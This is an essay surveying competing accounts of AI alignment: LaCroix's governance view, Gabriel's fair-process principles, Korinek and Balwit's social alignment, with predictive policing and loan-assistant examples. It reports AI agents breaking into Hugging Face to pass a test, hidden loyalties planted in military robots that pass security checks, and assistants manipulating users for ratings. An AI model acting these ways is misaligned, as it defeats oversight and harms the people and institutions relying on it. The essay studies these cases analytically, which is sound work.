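All this depends on somebody knowing about the harm, and the operator may have little reason to look for it. Korinek and Balwit propose impact assessments for AI, modelled on the environmental studies that governments require before anyone builds a highway or a pipeline. Großmann objects to judging alignment in hindsight, and compares the practice unfavourably with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. An assessment written before a system goes into use would also partly meet his objection, by recording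 what the operator could have known.

Korinek and Balwit go further and argue for imposing some norms directly on AI systems. One reason is that operators don't always comply with the norms that bind them. Another is that a well-meaning operator's system may not do what she intends, and required practices could help her. They observe that bias in lending is easier to establish when an algorithm makes the decisions than it was when individual loan officers made them. For example, a regulator can submit the same application to the bank's assistant a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name or district.

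A norm of this kind can make the two alignment problems conflict. Suppose the law requires the assistant to offer the ordinary rate to everyone who qualifies, and the bank tells it to charge more. An assistant that refuses is still serving the bank if the bank wants above all to obey the law. But if the bank would rather break the law and keep the money, the assistant cannot satisfy both the bank and the law, and a developer who builds it to follow the law has deliberately made it less directly aligned with the bank.

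It can also be hard to establish who should pay for harm when AI agents act on their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that places a harmful order and repeats it forty times before anyone looks. The orders affect the vendor, a rival, the manufacturer and, if the goods matter for safety, workers. The vendor's web page, the software that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the authority to place orders and the slow review all contributed to the harm. The work concludes that no liability rule can function without a record that traces the agent's actions back to its decisions.

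### Obedient systems and the seizure of power

The cost of surveillance was one unwritten protection against abuse. Another is that seizing control of a country requires many people to cooperate. Soldiers may refuse to fire, and officials may leak the plan or delay carrying it out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. AI systems that can do the same jobs would not resist in these ways unless someone designed them to.

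Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a coup could happen. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person alone. The leader of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass security tests and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to systems that far surpass humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use them to gather power until they can take over.

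The case of the loyal replacements is the hardest to explain for anyone who equates alignment with safety, because the machines are trying to do exactly what their operator wants, and every improvement in direct alignment makes them more useful to him. Robots with a secret loyalty are misaligned from the point of view of the army, which believes that they serve it, so research into detecting hidden aims would help in that case. Where a few people monopolise the best systems, the danger comes mainly from the monopoly.

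These scenarios are forecasts, and they assume AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials reliably enough for someone to depend on it in a coup. The agents in the Hugging Face incident would have been too unreliable, since they ignored their instructions. But the fact that direct alignment is unsolved is only limited reassurance, because a person who tried to seize power with AI systems would have few people left to supervise them, and the country might end up under the control of systems that nobody controls.

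The lorry example's remedy fails here because nobody can tax or sue a dictator who controls the tax office and the courts. Any protection has to be in place beforehand. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against using AI for coups, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A rule that a model must refuse to help with a coup applies directly to an AI system, while the advice about suppliers would make sense whatever the models were trying to do.

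Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist who runs an AI system for everyone's benefit could become a dictator. In theory, such an operator solves the social alignment problem, because the operator's goals are the same as society's. But the altruist may be wrong about what society wants, or society may change its mind. Korinek and Balwit consider this a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct the mistake.

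### Whether to call it alignment

Many people accept that all these harms are serious but object to calling them alignment problems. In their view, a coup carried out with obedient machines is misuse, cracked walls are a matter for property law, and night-time noise is an ordinary externality. Ajeya Cotra says in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* that perfect alignment would mean only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent, and that this is not enough to make AI good for the world.

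Economists have begun to count these effects without using the word "alignment". *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists effects of AI that a corrective tax might target, including pressure on electricity and water supplies, the replacement of workers, misinformation, discrimination and cyberattacks. Some of these have little to do with a system's goals. A data centre's water use burdens its neighbours whatever goals its models pursue, so even Korinek and Balwit's definition, which refers to those goals, does not obviously cover it. On misinformation, the paper argues that false content is cheap to produce, while users, platforms and public institutions pay to check and correct it. This raises the question of who should pay, which people might not ask if they only called the system "misaligned".

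The older names often suggest a remedy as well. Jha and colleagues ask researchers to use more specific terms for the sources of harm. Within the social sense of alignment, they separate harm caused by biased or unreliable training data from harm that powerful or malicious people do with AI. Ted needs better data, which would not stop a would-be dictator. If a newspaper reports both kinds of harm as alignment failures, its readers may conclude that the same engineers could fix them.

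Using one word for both problems can also misdirect money. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) note that alignment work matters commercially as well as for safety. They advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support specifically the work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. A government that funded "alignment" without asking which kind might subsidise making a product more obedient, which the developer already had a commercial reason to pay for.

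Still, there is a case for the broad label. Companies advertise their models as aligned, and the public may reasonably take this to mean that the models are good for people in general. Korinek and Balwit's question, "aligned with whom?", makes it harder for companies to give this impression when it is false. A narrow definition would work as well if it came with a clear statement of whose intentions it refers to, but in practice that statement is often missing.

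A better argument for calling these effects a matter of alignment is that some remedies for outsiders have to be built into the AI system. A tax can change a freight company's incentives, but somebody has to design a military system to refuse an order to attack parliament. Design also affects the scale of ordinary harms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates the expected harm from an agent by multiplying the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act and the extent to which an error spreads, then adding up the results for every party the agent's actions reach. An engineer who requires a person's approval after the first order reduces the harm to outsiders before any court gets involved.

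We can reasonably call a harm an alignment problem, then, if changing what a system will do could prevent it while everything else stays the same. Training a model to refuse to take part in a coup passes this test, at least if the plotters can't retrain it, but the data centre's water use doesn't. The loan assistant is a borderline case. An assistant that offered everybody the ordinary rate would prevent the harm to borrowers, but the bank could replace it with a more obedient one unless the law held every lender's assistant to the same rule.

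## The view that alignment is a problem of governance

People would have to write a law that held every lender's assistant to the same rule, check that banks obeyed it, and hear complaints from borrowers. On the governance view, alignment consists mainly of this kind of work. LaCroix argues for this view in detail, starting from what economists know about delegating work.

### Delegation

An earlier paper by LaCroix, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), gives the example of a homeowner who hires an estate agent. The homeowner, who is the principal, wants the best price, while the agent may prefer a quick sale. She can't see how hard he works (a problem economists call moral hazard), and she couldn't fully judge his ability before she hired him (adverse selection). Even if both know he did a poor job, she may be unable to prove it in court.

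In the idealised economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent act in her interest, even if he wants something else. But an agent who wants exactly what she wants may still fail to act in her interest if one of them lacks information. LaCroix concludes that, between people, conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem.

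His structural definition applies this to AI. The value alignment problem can arise when a human principal delegates a task to an AI agent and either (a) the system's objective function differs from the principal's true objective, or (b) the principal and the system have unequal information. An objective function is the mathematical statement of what developers build a system to optimise. Since there may be many principals, LaCroix sorts failures along three axes, which he calls objectives, information and principals. A system with a perfect objective can still fail because nobody can check its output, and an accurate and transparent system can still serve one group at another's expense. Progress along one axis can also cause problems along another. For example, consulting more people makes it harder to state a single objective.

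### Predictive policing

LaCroix's main example is software that uses crime records to suggest where to send police patrols. Its purpose, charitably described, is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers use past arrests as a proxy, but arrests are a better measure of where the police have been than of where crime will happen. A heavily policed district produces more arrests, which lead the software to recommend more patrols there. This is a failure along the objectives axis.

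Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the effect in 2016 with an algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they used Oakland's drug-crime records for 2010 to forecast drug crime for each day of 2011, and compared the police records with estimates from a national health survey. The Markup (2021) reports that the software would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates.

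Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that such a loop can start even if the police record crime without prejudice. In their model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the department draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

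Let p be the share of red balls, and let a and b be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to A and to B. On a given day, A gains a ball with probability p × a, and B with probability (1 − p) × b. New records therefore depend on both where the officer went and how much crime there is. If nine balls in ten are red and the districts have the same crime rate, nine in ten new records come from A. If the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the model ends up sending the officer to B every day.

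The proof also suggests a repair. The department keeps the record of a crime found in A with probability 1 − p, and of one found in B with probability p, and discards the rest. A now gains a ball with probability p × a × (1 − p), and B with probability (1 − p) × b × p. These probabilities are in the ratio a to b whatever p is, so the urn's mix can come to reflect the true rates. Ensign and colleagues tried this on the two Oakland districts with the most recorded crime. The busier one should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. The original urn settled on 100 per cent, and the repaired one on roughly the right share. Filtering PredPol's inputs in the same way also brought its forecasts close to the right share, though they remained noisy. The repair may fail if the crimes that police find and residents report don't reflect the true rates.

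LaCroix's description doesn't fit every such product. Most of them forecast crimes that victims report, such as burglary. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), examined a trial of one in Los Angeles. Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map with 20 small target areas. Whether the algorithm or a human analyst chose the areas was decided at random, and the officers weren't told which had chosen them. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but recorded crime there also doubled or nearly doubled, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

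Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol. Their trial shows only that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, who may have been biased themselves. Since the algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, a gradual distortion of the crime records would probably have affected both. Lum, answering critics for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, adds that victims' reports can be skewed too, because some communities call the police less often than others.

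LaCroix says much less about how the other two axes apply to policing. On information, he says that biased data hides how unequally informed developers, police and residents are. A police department that relies on its own records will see plenty of crime wherever it patrols, and may take this as proof that the forecasts are accurate. Lum and Isaac could show otherwise because they had a health survey that didn't depend on the police.

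The comparison with the estate agent is weaker here than it looks. In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of the textbook in which LaCroix set out the same axes, Nyrup (2026) accepts the objectives axis but doubts this analogy. The estate agent knows how hard he worked, but an AI system doesn't necessarily have any information about its own behaviour, and may not be able to use it as a person would. In the policing case, the software's developers are the ones who know more than the police department, so the department has the ordinary problem of a buyer who knows less than the seller.

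On the principals axis, LaCroix points out that the communities most affected by the model have the least opportunity to correct it. Ensign and colleagues' repair doesn't change this. They took effective policing to mean that each district's share of the police matches its share of the crime. Residents might prefer fewer patrols for drug offences and more for burglary, or money for street lighting, and filtering the data can't settle whether they should get what they prefer.

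### Who the principals are, and how many

LaCroix divides the possible principals into two overlapping groups, stakeholders and shareholders. He uses "shareholders" for the people directly involved in creating, deploying or profiting from a system, including regulators, end users and consumers, whether or not they own any shares. He expects misalignment to be worst where the stakeholders are not also shareholders. This fits the policing case, because the residents who live with the patrols are stakeholders but, unlike the officers who use the maps, not shareholders.

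It fits the bank's loan assistant less well. The applicants use the assistant, so they count as shareholders, along with the bank that overcharges them and the regulator who might stop it. But LaCroix also says that shareholders have privileged access to a system's design, and gives developers, firms and regulators as examples. The applicants have no such access. It would be more useful to separate the people who can inspect and change a system from those who can't.

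Nyrup objects to the other end of the list. Suppose a child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, and she never used any of the technology made from them. Her death is a grave injustice, but Nyrup doubts that calling it a problem of delegation helps us understand it, since part of the injustice is that she had no role in any delegation. Similarly, the townspeople kept awake by the freight company's lorries have a claim against the company even though the routing agent was never meant to act for them. Nyrup suggests reserving the term "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treating it as part of a broader class of problems about delegating tasks.

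LaCroix's scaling hypothesis is that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, as people use them in more settings, and as the people they affect become more diverse. Larger models are harder to inspect, and a single model has to serve people who want incompatible things. By contrast, he thinks AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded partly because it had a narrow target that scientists could state precisely and few people had a direct stake in it.

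The hypothesis is plausible, and LaCroix presents it as a structural claim, not a theorem. But AlphaFold differs from a chatbot in several ways, so we can't infer from its success which difference matters. PredPol's software did one job for one kind of customer, yet predictive policing is LaCroix's leading example of misalignment, which suggests that narrowness is not enough. A clear and agreed standard of success may matter more than how general the system is.

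### The argument for governance

LaCroix's argument can be stated as five premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can be misaligned along any of the three axes, and a repair along one may leave the others as they were.
2. A system is only ever aligned relative to some principal, and principals disagree.
3. An AI system has no values of its own, so misalignment comes from the objectives people give it and the conditions in which they do so.
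4. For complex aims, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, so somebody has to judge what is good enough.
5. Managing misalignment along all three axes takes institutions that can set objectives, inspect systems and hear objections.
6. Therefore, alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance.

The policing case supports the claim that fixing one fault may leave others in place, since a filter can stop the feedback loop without giving residents any say. The other premises need more discussion.

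### Whether institutions show where the fault is

LaCroix matches institutions to axes. Regulators and liability rules affect which objectives developers choose, audits and incident reports spread information, and public consultation widens the set of people whose interests count. But the need for an institution doesn't show where a fault lies. Many countries require car inspections, which make drivers safer, yet worn brakes are still a fault in the car. Similarly, a police department may need an outside auditor to find a feedback loop that an engineer then removes.

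LaCroix could accept this. He says his account complements technical work, such as training from human feedback and research into how models work internally. His premises support his claim that alignment is a matter of governance "rather than engineering alone", but they don't yet show that governance is more fundamental than engineering.

His case is stronger where people disagree about what a system is for. Everybody agrees that brakes should stop the car, so inspectors only have to check whether they do. But people disagree about whether police patrols should follow recorded crime, and an engineer doesn't know what would count as a fault until somebody with the authority to decide has chosen an aim. LaCroix adds that even a fair procedure for choosing the aim would leave the problems of imperfect proxies and unequal information.

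### Alignment with a named principal

LaCroix says that a model may be well aligned with one principal and misaligned with another. Someone who thinks alignment is a property of systems can agree and ask him to name the principal. Once we know what the police wanted from PredPol, whether the software delivered it is a fact about the software in the setting where they used it.

Researchers can test such facts. The Los Angeles police, for example, wanted less crime. At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Researchers could also test the same software against the residents' aims. The two results might conflict, but both could still be true.

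Facts of this kind depend on something outside the system. If a new police chief cares only about violent crime, burglary forecasts that suited her predecessor won't suit her, even though the code is the same. LaCroix is therefore right that alignment isn't a single technical property that a developer could certify once for everyone. But his argument is compatible with there being many such properties, one for each principal and aim, and Christiano's version of the system-property view requires only the one that concerns the operator.

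The information axis causes a further difficulty. Suppose two police departments buy the same program, but only one receives full documentation. By LaCroix's definition, the other may have an alignment problem that the first avoids, even if the program does exactly what both departments want. The second department does have a problem, because it can't tell whether to trust the program, but a system can be aligned even if no one can confirm it. Nyrup remarks that the structural definition doesn't directly specify what misalignment is, only the conditions in which the problem can arise. A department buying software could therefore use the definition as a checklist, but it would be a poor way to judge whether the software is aligned.

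### Whether AI has values of its own

According to LaCroix, people come to a job with values, whereas an artificial agent has only the objectives that humans designed and optimised. When the agent goes wrong, it is therefore because humans specified its objectives incompletely or incorrectly, not because of the agent's will.

The Hugging Face incident is hard to describe in these terms. Nobody at OpenAI specified breaking into another company as an objective, although its training had rewarded models for getting round tasks. LaCroix could reply that the reward was a proxy, that OpenAI chose it, and that the failure therefore belongs on the objectives axis. This seems right about where the behaviour came from. But if the developers had simply programmed what the agents were trying to do, they would not have had to read transcripts afterwards to find out what it was.

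The claim that an AI system has no values of its own still holds if "values of its own" means values that don't come from design or training. But then we can conclude little from it about who is at fault, since people also get many of their values from their upbringing. If the claim means that a system has only the aims its developers specified, the incident is evidence against it, though the agents' written reasoning isn't conclusive.

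The incident also shows a problem with how LaCroix sorts failures. He places inner alignment on the information axis. Inner alignment is whether a trained system has taken on the objective its developers trained it for. Better information would help OpenAI discover an unwanted aim, but the aim would remain until somebody retrained the model.

Economics offers limited help with such cases. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, a post co-written by Tom Davidson, reports that most principal-agent models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. A search for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent found two. Daniel Garrett, an economist consulted for the post, discussed a principal who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide. If she doesn't know that a certain chemical reaction would achieve this by killing everyone, she may end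 up rewarding the agent for causing it. Garrett thought economists rarely study this sort of ignorance because the result is so obvious. The post also describes Christiano's conjecture that training can produce patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, and finds that the economic models don't address whether AI systems would use such influence against people.

If AI systems had aims that nobody intended, they would need outside supervision even more. Such aims are therefore compatible with LaCroix's call for institutions, but they weaken the argument that the machine contributes nothing of its own, so misalignment comes from human arrangements.

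### Whether anyone can measure misalignment

LaCroix argues that we would need a formal statement of a complex aim to score how well a system serves it, and that developers rely on proxies because they don't have one. If they could measure the gap between the proxy and the aim, they could use the measurement to design a better proxy. He concludes that measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle for sufficiently complex aims, and that people deciding whether to deploy a system have to weigh the possible harms under uncertainty.

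The Oakland study measured part of such a gap. HRDAG explains that the researchers chose drug crime because public health surveys provide data on drug use that doesn't come from the police. These surveys are also a proxy, since people use drugs away from home and may not answer truthfully. But their faults differ from those of arrest records, so a large disagreement between the two is informative. LaCroix could reply that drug use is easier to count than public safety. That's true, but this reply limits his claim to aims for which nobody can find independent evidence.

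A measurement can also be useful for checking a system but unsuitable as a new target. A health survey is too slow and expensive to guide daily patrols. If a department rewarded officers for matching the survey, they might record crimes in whatever way produced a match, and the survey would stop being a useful check. So someone who can measure the gap may not be able to close it.

Useful comparisons don't need a complete scale either. A doctor can tell that a patient is getting worse without a formal definition of health, and a department can tell that a program that sends every patrol to one district is worse than one that sends 57 per cent of them there. LaCroix himself needs such comparisons. Without them, nobody could test his scaling hypothesis that alignment gets harder as systems grow, or answer his question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost.

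He is more convincing when he says that every measure includes a judgement about which errors matter and to whom. In Los Angeles, researchers found that the algorithm didn't lead to more biased arrests than human analysts did. In Oakland, researchers found that police records didn't match the best estimates of where people used drugs. Both findings could be correct, since they answer different questions. Even with more data, a city deciding whether to buy the software would still have to choose how much weight to give each.

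### Institutions inside the machine

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) also approaches alignment through economics, but places the institutions in the organisation of AI systems. Chai compares training from human feedback to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where police have to watch every interaction. In a city with good laws and customs, most people behave well unsupervised because they gain more by trading than by cheating. Chai wants to organise AI systems like the second city.

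The proposed system has five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. If the system made up an answer to satisfy a user with little computation, the knowledge module would detect a conflict with its stored facts, and the modules that helped produce the answer would receive fewer resources in later rounds. Over time, the modules would lose more resources by making up answers than by working out true ones. People would decide which modules exist, set how strongly each one restrains the others, and watch for warning signs, such as the rules module losing nearly all its resources.

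This example is hypothetical, and Chai offers no test in which such a system stops fabricating. Chai also warns that the competition might settle into a stable but useless state, with every module producing bland, noncommittal answers because those are the easiest to produce. Both Chai and LaCroix regard alignment as something people have to keep correcting, and both expect imperfect results.

Chai holds that robust alignment must be a property of the system's internal organisation, which is closer to the system-property view than the paper's title suggests, whereas LaCroix's institutions are outside the system and determine who chooses its aims and who can object to them. Chai concedes that the framework can't determine which values to build in, and that the people who set the internal costs have interests and blind spots. The bank could therefore give its loan assistant all five modules,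 assign a high internal cost to every discount for a borrower, and end up with an assistant that overcharges people more reliably than before.

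## The view that systems should follow principles chosen by a fair process

Chai's modules would enforce whatever costs the bank assigned to them, so borrowers would still need a way to challenge the bank's choice. On the fair-process view, they could appeal to principles that everyone affected by the assistant could accept as fairly chosen. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, then at the AI company DeepMind, laid the groundwork for this view in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He first distinguished six things an AI system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

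### One request and six targets

Gabriel mostly considers one person using one agent. Suppose Dan, a self-employed plumber, needs his van for a job on Monday, but it broke down on Thursday. He tells his AI assistant, "Get me £2,000 today." A payday lender will lend him the money within the hour at a ruinous rate. A bank will lend it on Friday, with small repayments spread over five years. A credit union will also lend it on Friday and charges much less than either, but it requires a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if Dan can't.

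An assistant aligned with Dan's instructions takes the payday loan, because he said "today". Gabriel compares this literalism to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it. He also cites an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in a racing game. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

If the assistant aligns with Dan's expressed intentions, it works out that "today" meant "in time to get the van fixed", and rejects the payday loan. Christiano's definition of alignment requires roughly this much and no more. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on getting systems to follow intentions rather than literal instructions, which may take a thorough knowledge of language and customs. But people can intend things that are foolish or harmful, and a fast system will face choices that its user has formed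 no intention about. Dan, for example, hasn't thought about how to choose between the bank and the credit union.

The assistant could instead infer Dan's preferences from his behaviour (his revealed preferences). Dan has always picked the smallest monthly payment, so it would pick the bank. But his record would look the same if he had never read the total cost. Gabriel points out that any pattern of behaviour fits many different goals, and that people's choices may reflect addiction, malice or low expectations. For example, someone whom lenders have refused for years may stop asking for good terms.

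Informed preferences, which Gabriel also calls ideal preferences, are those Dan would have if he were rational and knew the facts. If he saw the totals, he would want the credit union's loan. His sister would guarantee it as long as she didn't find out about his other debts, and Dan would be happy not to tell her. More information wouldn't change his mind. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including a harmful one.

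To serve Dan's interests, the assistant does what is objectively best for him, even if he wants something else. For example, it would refuse to help him borrow money to gamble. But the cheap loan is good for Dan, and he gets it only if his sister doesn't know about his debts. Gabriel makes the same point about theft, which may be in a person's interest even though they have no right to steal.

An assistant that aligns with values does what an individual or a society believes it morally ought to do. It could arrange the credit union's loan on condition that Dan tells his sister about his debts. Gabriel prefers this target because a set of principles can combine the other targets, so that Dan still directs the assistant within limits that protect other people. But someone has to decide whose values to use, and Dan may sincerely believe that his debts are none of his sister's business.

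### Fair principles and true ones

One answer is that the assistant should follow the true principles of morality, whatever Dan believes. Gabriel doubts that anyone has found them. The leading theories in Western philosophy either have implications that strike most people as wrong or leave too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory would have no reliable way to convince everyone else. Reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value, which John Rawls, the political philosopher on whom Gabriel draws most, called the fact of reasonable pluralism. A company that built powerful AI around a single moral doctrine would impose that doctrine on people who reject it, and Gabriel warns that this could lead to domination.

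Some philosophers suggest assigning a probability to each moral theory and weighing the options accordingly. Gabriel replies that this doesn't remove the disagreement. Someone who gives utilitarianism a 60 per cent chance of being true still has to justify that figure to someone who gives it 5 per cent.

His alternative is to look for a fair way to choose principles when people disagree about morality. They need to agree only on how an assistant should behave, and can keep their own beliefs and accept a principle for different reasons. One person might want assistants to warn guarantors because she thinks concealment is a sin, and another because he thinks warnings prevent hardship.

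This approach still makes a moral assumption, since Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. Someone who believes that the wisest should rule has no reason to accept a process that gives everybody equal standing. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting affected people choose the rules with leaving the choice to experts on ethics. One argument for the democratic approach is that it produces better outcomes, and another is that it prevents experts from exercising authority they don't legitimately have. Gabriel's worry about domination is an argument of the second kind, so proof that experts choose better rules would not answer it.

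### Three ways to find fair principles

Gabriel first suggests looking for principles that people around the world already share. He doesn't think each society's own idea of justice is enough, because some societies support oppressive practices and because AI, like the internet, crosses borders. Human rights are his best candidate, since people defend them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence, and give little help in choosing among permissible goals. A right against discrimination might stop the bank's loan assistant from charging borrowers more because of their race, but no widely recognised right entitles a borrower to the price that a better-informed neighbour pays.

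Anna Jobin and colleagues, whom Gabriel cites, compared 84 ethics codes for AI and found that shared words had different meanings in different codes. For example, two codes may both call for fairness when one concerns only biased procedures and the other also covers who gains and who loses. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were poorly represented.

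One could also ask what people would agree to if nobody could favour themselves. Rawls imagined them choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

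Suppose 100 people borrow the same sum from the bank. The assistant charges £200 in interest to the 70 who know what other lenders charge and £500 to the 30 who don't. Charging everyone £290 would bring in the same total, £29,000. A person behind the veil who cared only about the average cost would have no preference, because the average is £290 either way. One who worried about being among the 30 would choose the single price. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) found in experiments that people behind a veil more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and that reasoning about fairness explained this better than attitudes to risk. But if the single price led some of the poorest to go without a loan, they might become the worst-off, and the same principle could favour the assistant's present prices.

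Gabriel also considers combining people's actual views, either by adding up their preferences or through discussion and voting. No voting method is perfect, but people have actually endorsed the result of a vote, unlike the result of a thought experiment, and Gabriel thinks this makes the principles binding in a way they otherwise wouldn't be. But the 70 borrowers who pay £200 would each pay £90 more under the single price. If all the borrowers vote for whichever arrangement charges them less, the present one wins by 70 to 30.

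### The fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop these ideas into an account of alignment. They first argue that two common standards, that AI should do what people intend and that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance to systems that deal with several parties in many settings. The loan assistant is honest and very helpful to the bank, but the instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether it should help the bank or the applicant when it can't help both.

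Gabriel and Keeling also think people defend these standards with the wrong kind of reason. A developer who shows that an assistant does what its customers want hasn't justified it to anyone else. On their account, an AI system's operation must be justified to everyone its actions affect, even though those people disagree about values. Political philosophers call this public justification. Gabriel and Keeling conclude that AI systems should be aligned with the principles that a fair process produces. They expect such a process to produce a complete set of principles, which vary by context.

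The paper's subtitle describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on alignment, applies John Broome's theory of fairness to AI. In that theory, a claim is a reason to give a person something because it is owed to that person. Dan's neighbours might be pleased if he got a cheap loan, which is a reason to give him one but not a claim. His sister does have a claim to know what she is guaranteeing, because Dan owes her that information.

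Since Gabriel and Keeling want a justification that addresses everyone a system influences, they can't limit claims to operators and users. The sister has a claim even though she never used the assistant. But on Broome's theory, fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This explains what was wrong with the freight company's shortcut, which cracked the walls of ten cottages but scored well when we added up gains and losses. Each owner's claim to an undamaged house is much stronger than the company's claim to a quicker route, and a bigger profit doesn't make the company's claim any stronger.

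Fairness may also require some randomness in automated decisions, as *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues. If every bank ranked applicants with the same program, they would all refuse the applicant just below the cut-off, although her claim was almost as strong as that of the applicant just above it. A lottery among the borderline cases would give her some chance of being accepted.

What people can claim from a system also depends on its job. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and Franklin propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake. An assistant acting as Dan's adviser should presumably be more candid with him about prices than one that openly works for a lender.

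### The four-party account

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report from Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Arianna Manzini, Keeling and many colleagues describe alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another. They list six ways in which this can happen, illustrated here with other examples:

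- The system gains at the user's expense, for instance by manipulating him into giving it high ratings.
- The system gains at society's expense, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a passing score.
- The developer gains at the user's expense, for instance through an assistant that encourages lonely people to keep paying for its company.
- The developer gains at society's expense, for instance by letting an assistant spread false stories that attract customers.
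- The user gains at society's expense, for instance by using an assistant to commit fraud.
- The user gains at the developer's expense, for instance by tricking an assistant into promises that the developer must honour.

An assistant that obeyed its user perfectly could still commit fraud for him. This would be misalignment under the four-party account but not under Christiano's definition.

Every paid product favours its developer to some extent, so applying the word "disproportionately" requires a principle for deciding how much is too much. A fair process is supposed to supply that principle. The bank also doesn't clearly fit into the account, since it didn't train the model and doesn't ask it for loans. Many businesses that build on other companies' models are in the same position.

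### Following principles and justifying them

The fair-process view falls between the system-property view and the governance view. Researchers can test whether an assistant follows a given principle because that is a fact about the assistant, much as the system-property view requires. But the governance view is right that no test of the assistant can show whether the principle is the right one to follow, since that depends on whether someone can justify it to the people it affects.

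Suppose two banks run identical assistants that charge everyone £290. One bank's managers chose the rule alone, while the other bank's managers agreed it with borrowers. If alignment requires an actual fair process, only the second bank's assistant is aligned, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is counterfeit because of who printed it. If alignment only requires that a fair process would have led to the same rule, both assistants may be aligned. The veil of ignorance suggests the hypothetical test, and voting suggests the actual one. The hypothetical test is easier to apply, but it's also easier to abuse, since managers can claim to know what borrowers would have agreed to.

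It can also be hard to tell whether a system is following its principles. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine how they apply in a particular case. He cites findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. Somebody has to interpret them, and a model in effect does so whenever it answers. An auditor who examines a fixed set of answers may therefore miss failures that appear only in use. A loan assistant could pass a test on a hundred sample applications and still interpret "suitable loan" in the bank's favour when a real applicant sounds rushed.

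Hadfield (2025) says in *Alignment is social* that static documents such as constitutions are not enough. She wants AI systems to understand a society's shared norms and adapt as those norms change. But such a system has more to interpret than one that follows a written list, so people still need a way to correct it when it gets the norms wrong.

### The rules that developers write

Developers already set out principles for their models in published documents called behaviour specifications. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, its model, Claude, should give most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (here, the businesses that build products on Claude), and then to users. The ranking isn't absolute. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them, and Claude should refuse if Anthropic itself asks for something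 seriously unethical. Anthropic calls these three parties Claude's principals. Claude doesn't have to obey or represent anyone else, but it should take their wellbeing into account. If it negotiates for a user, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side.

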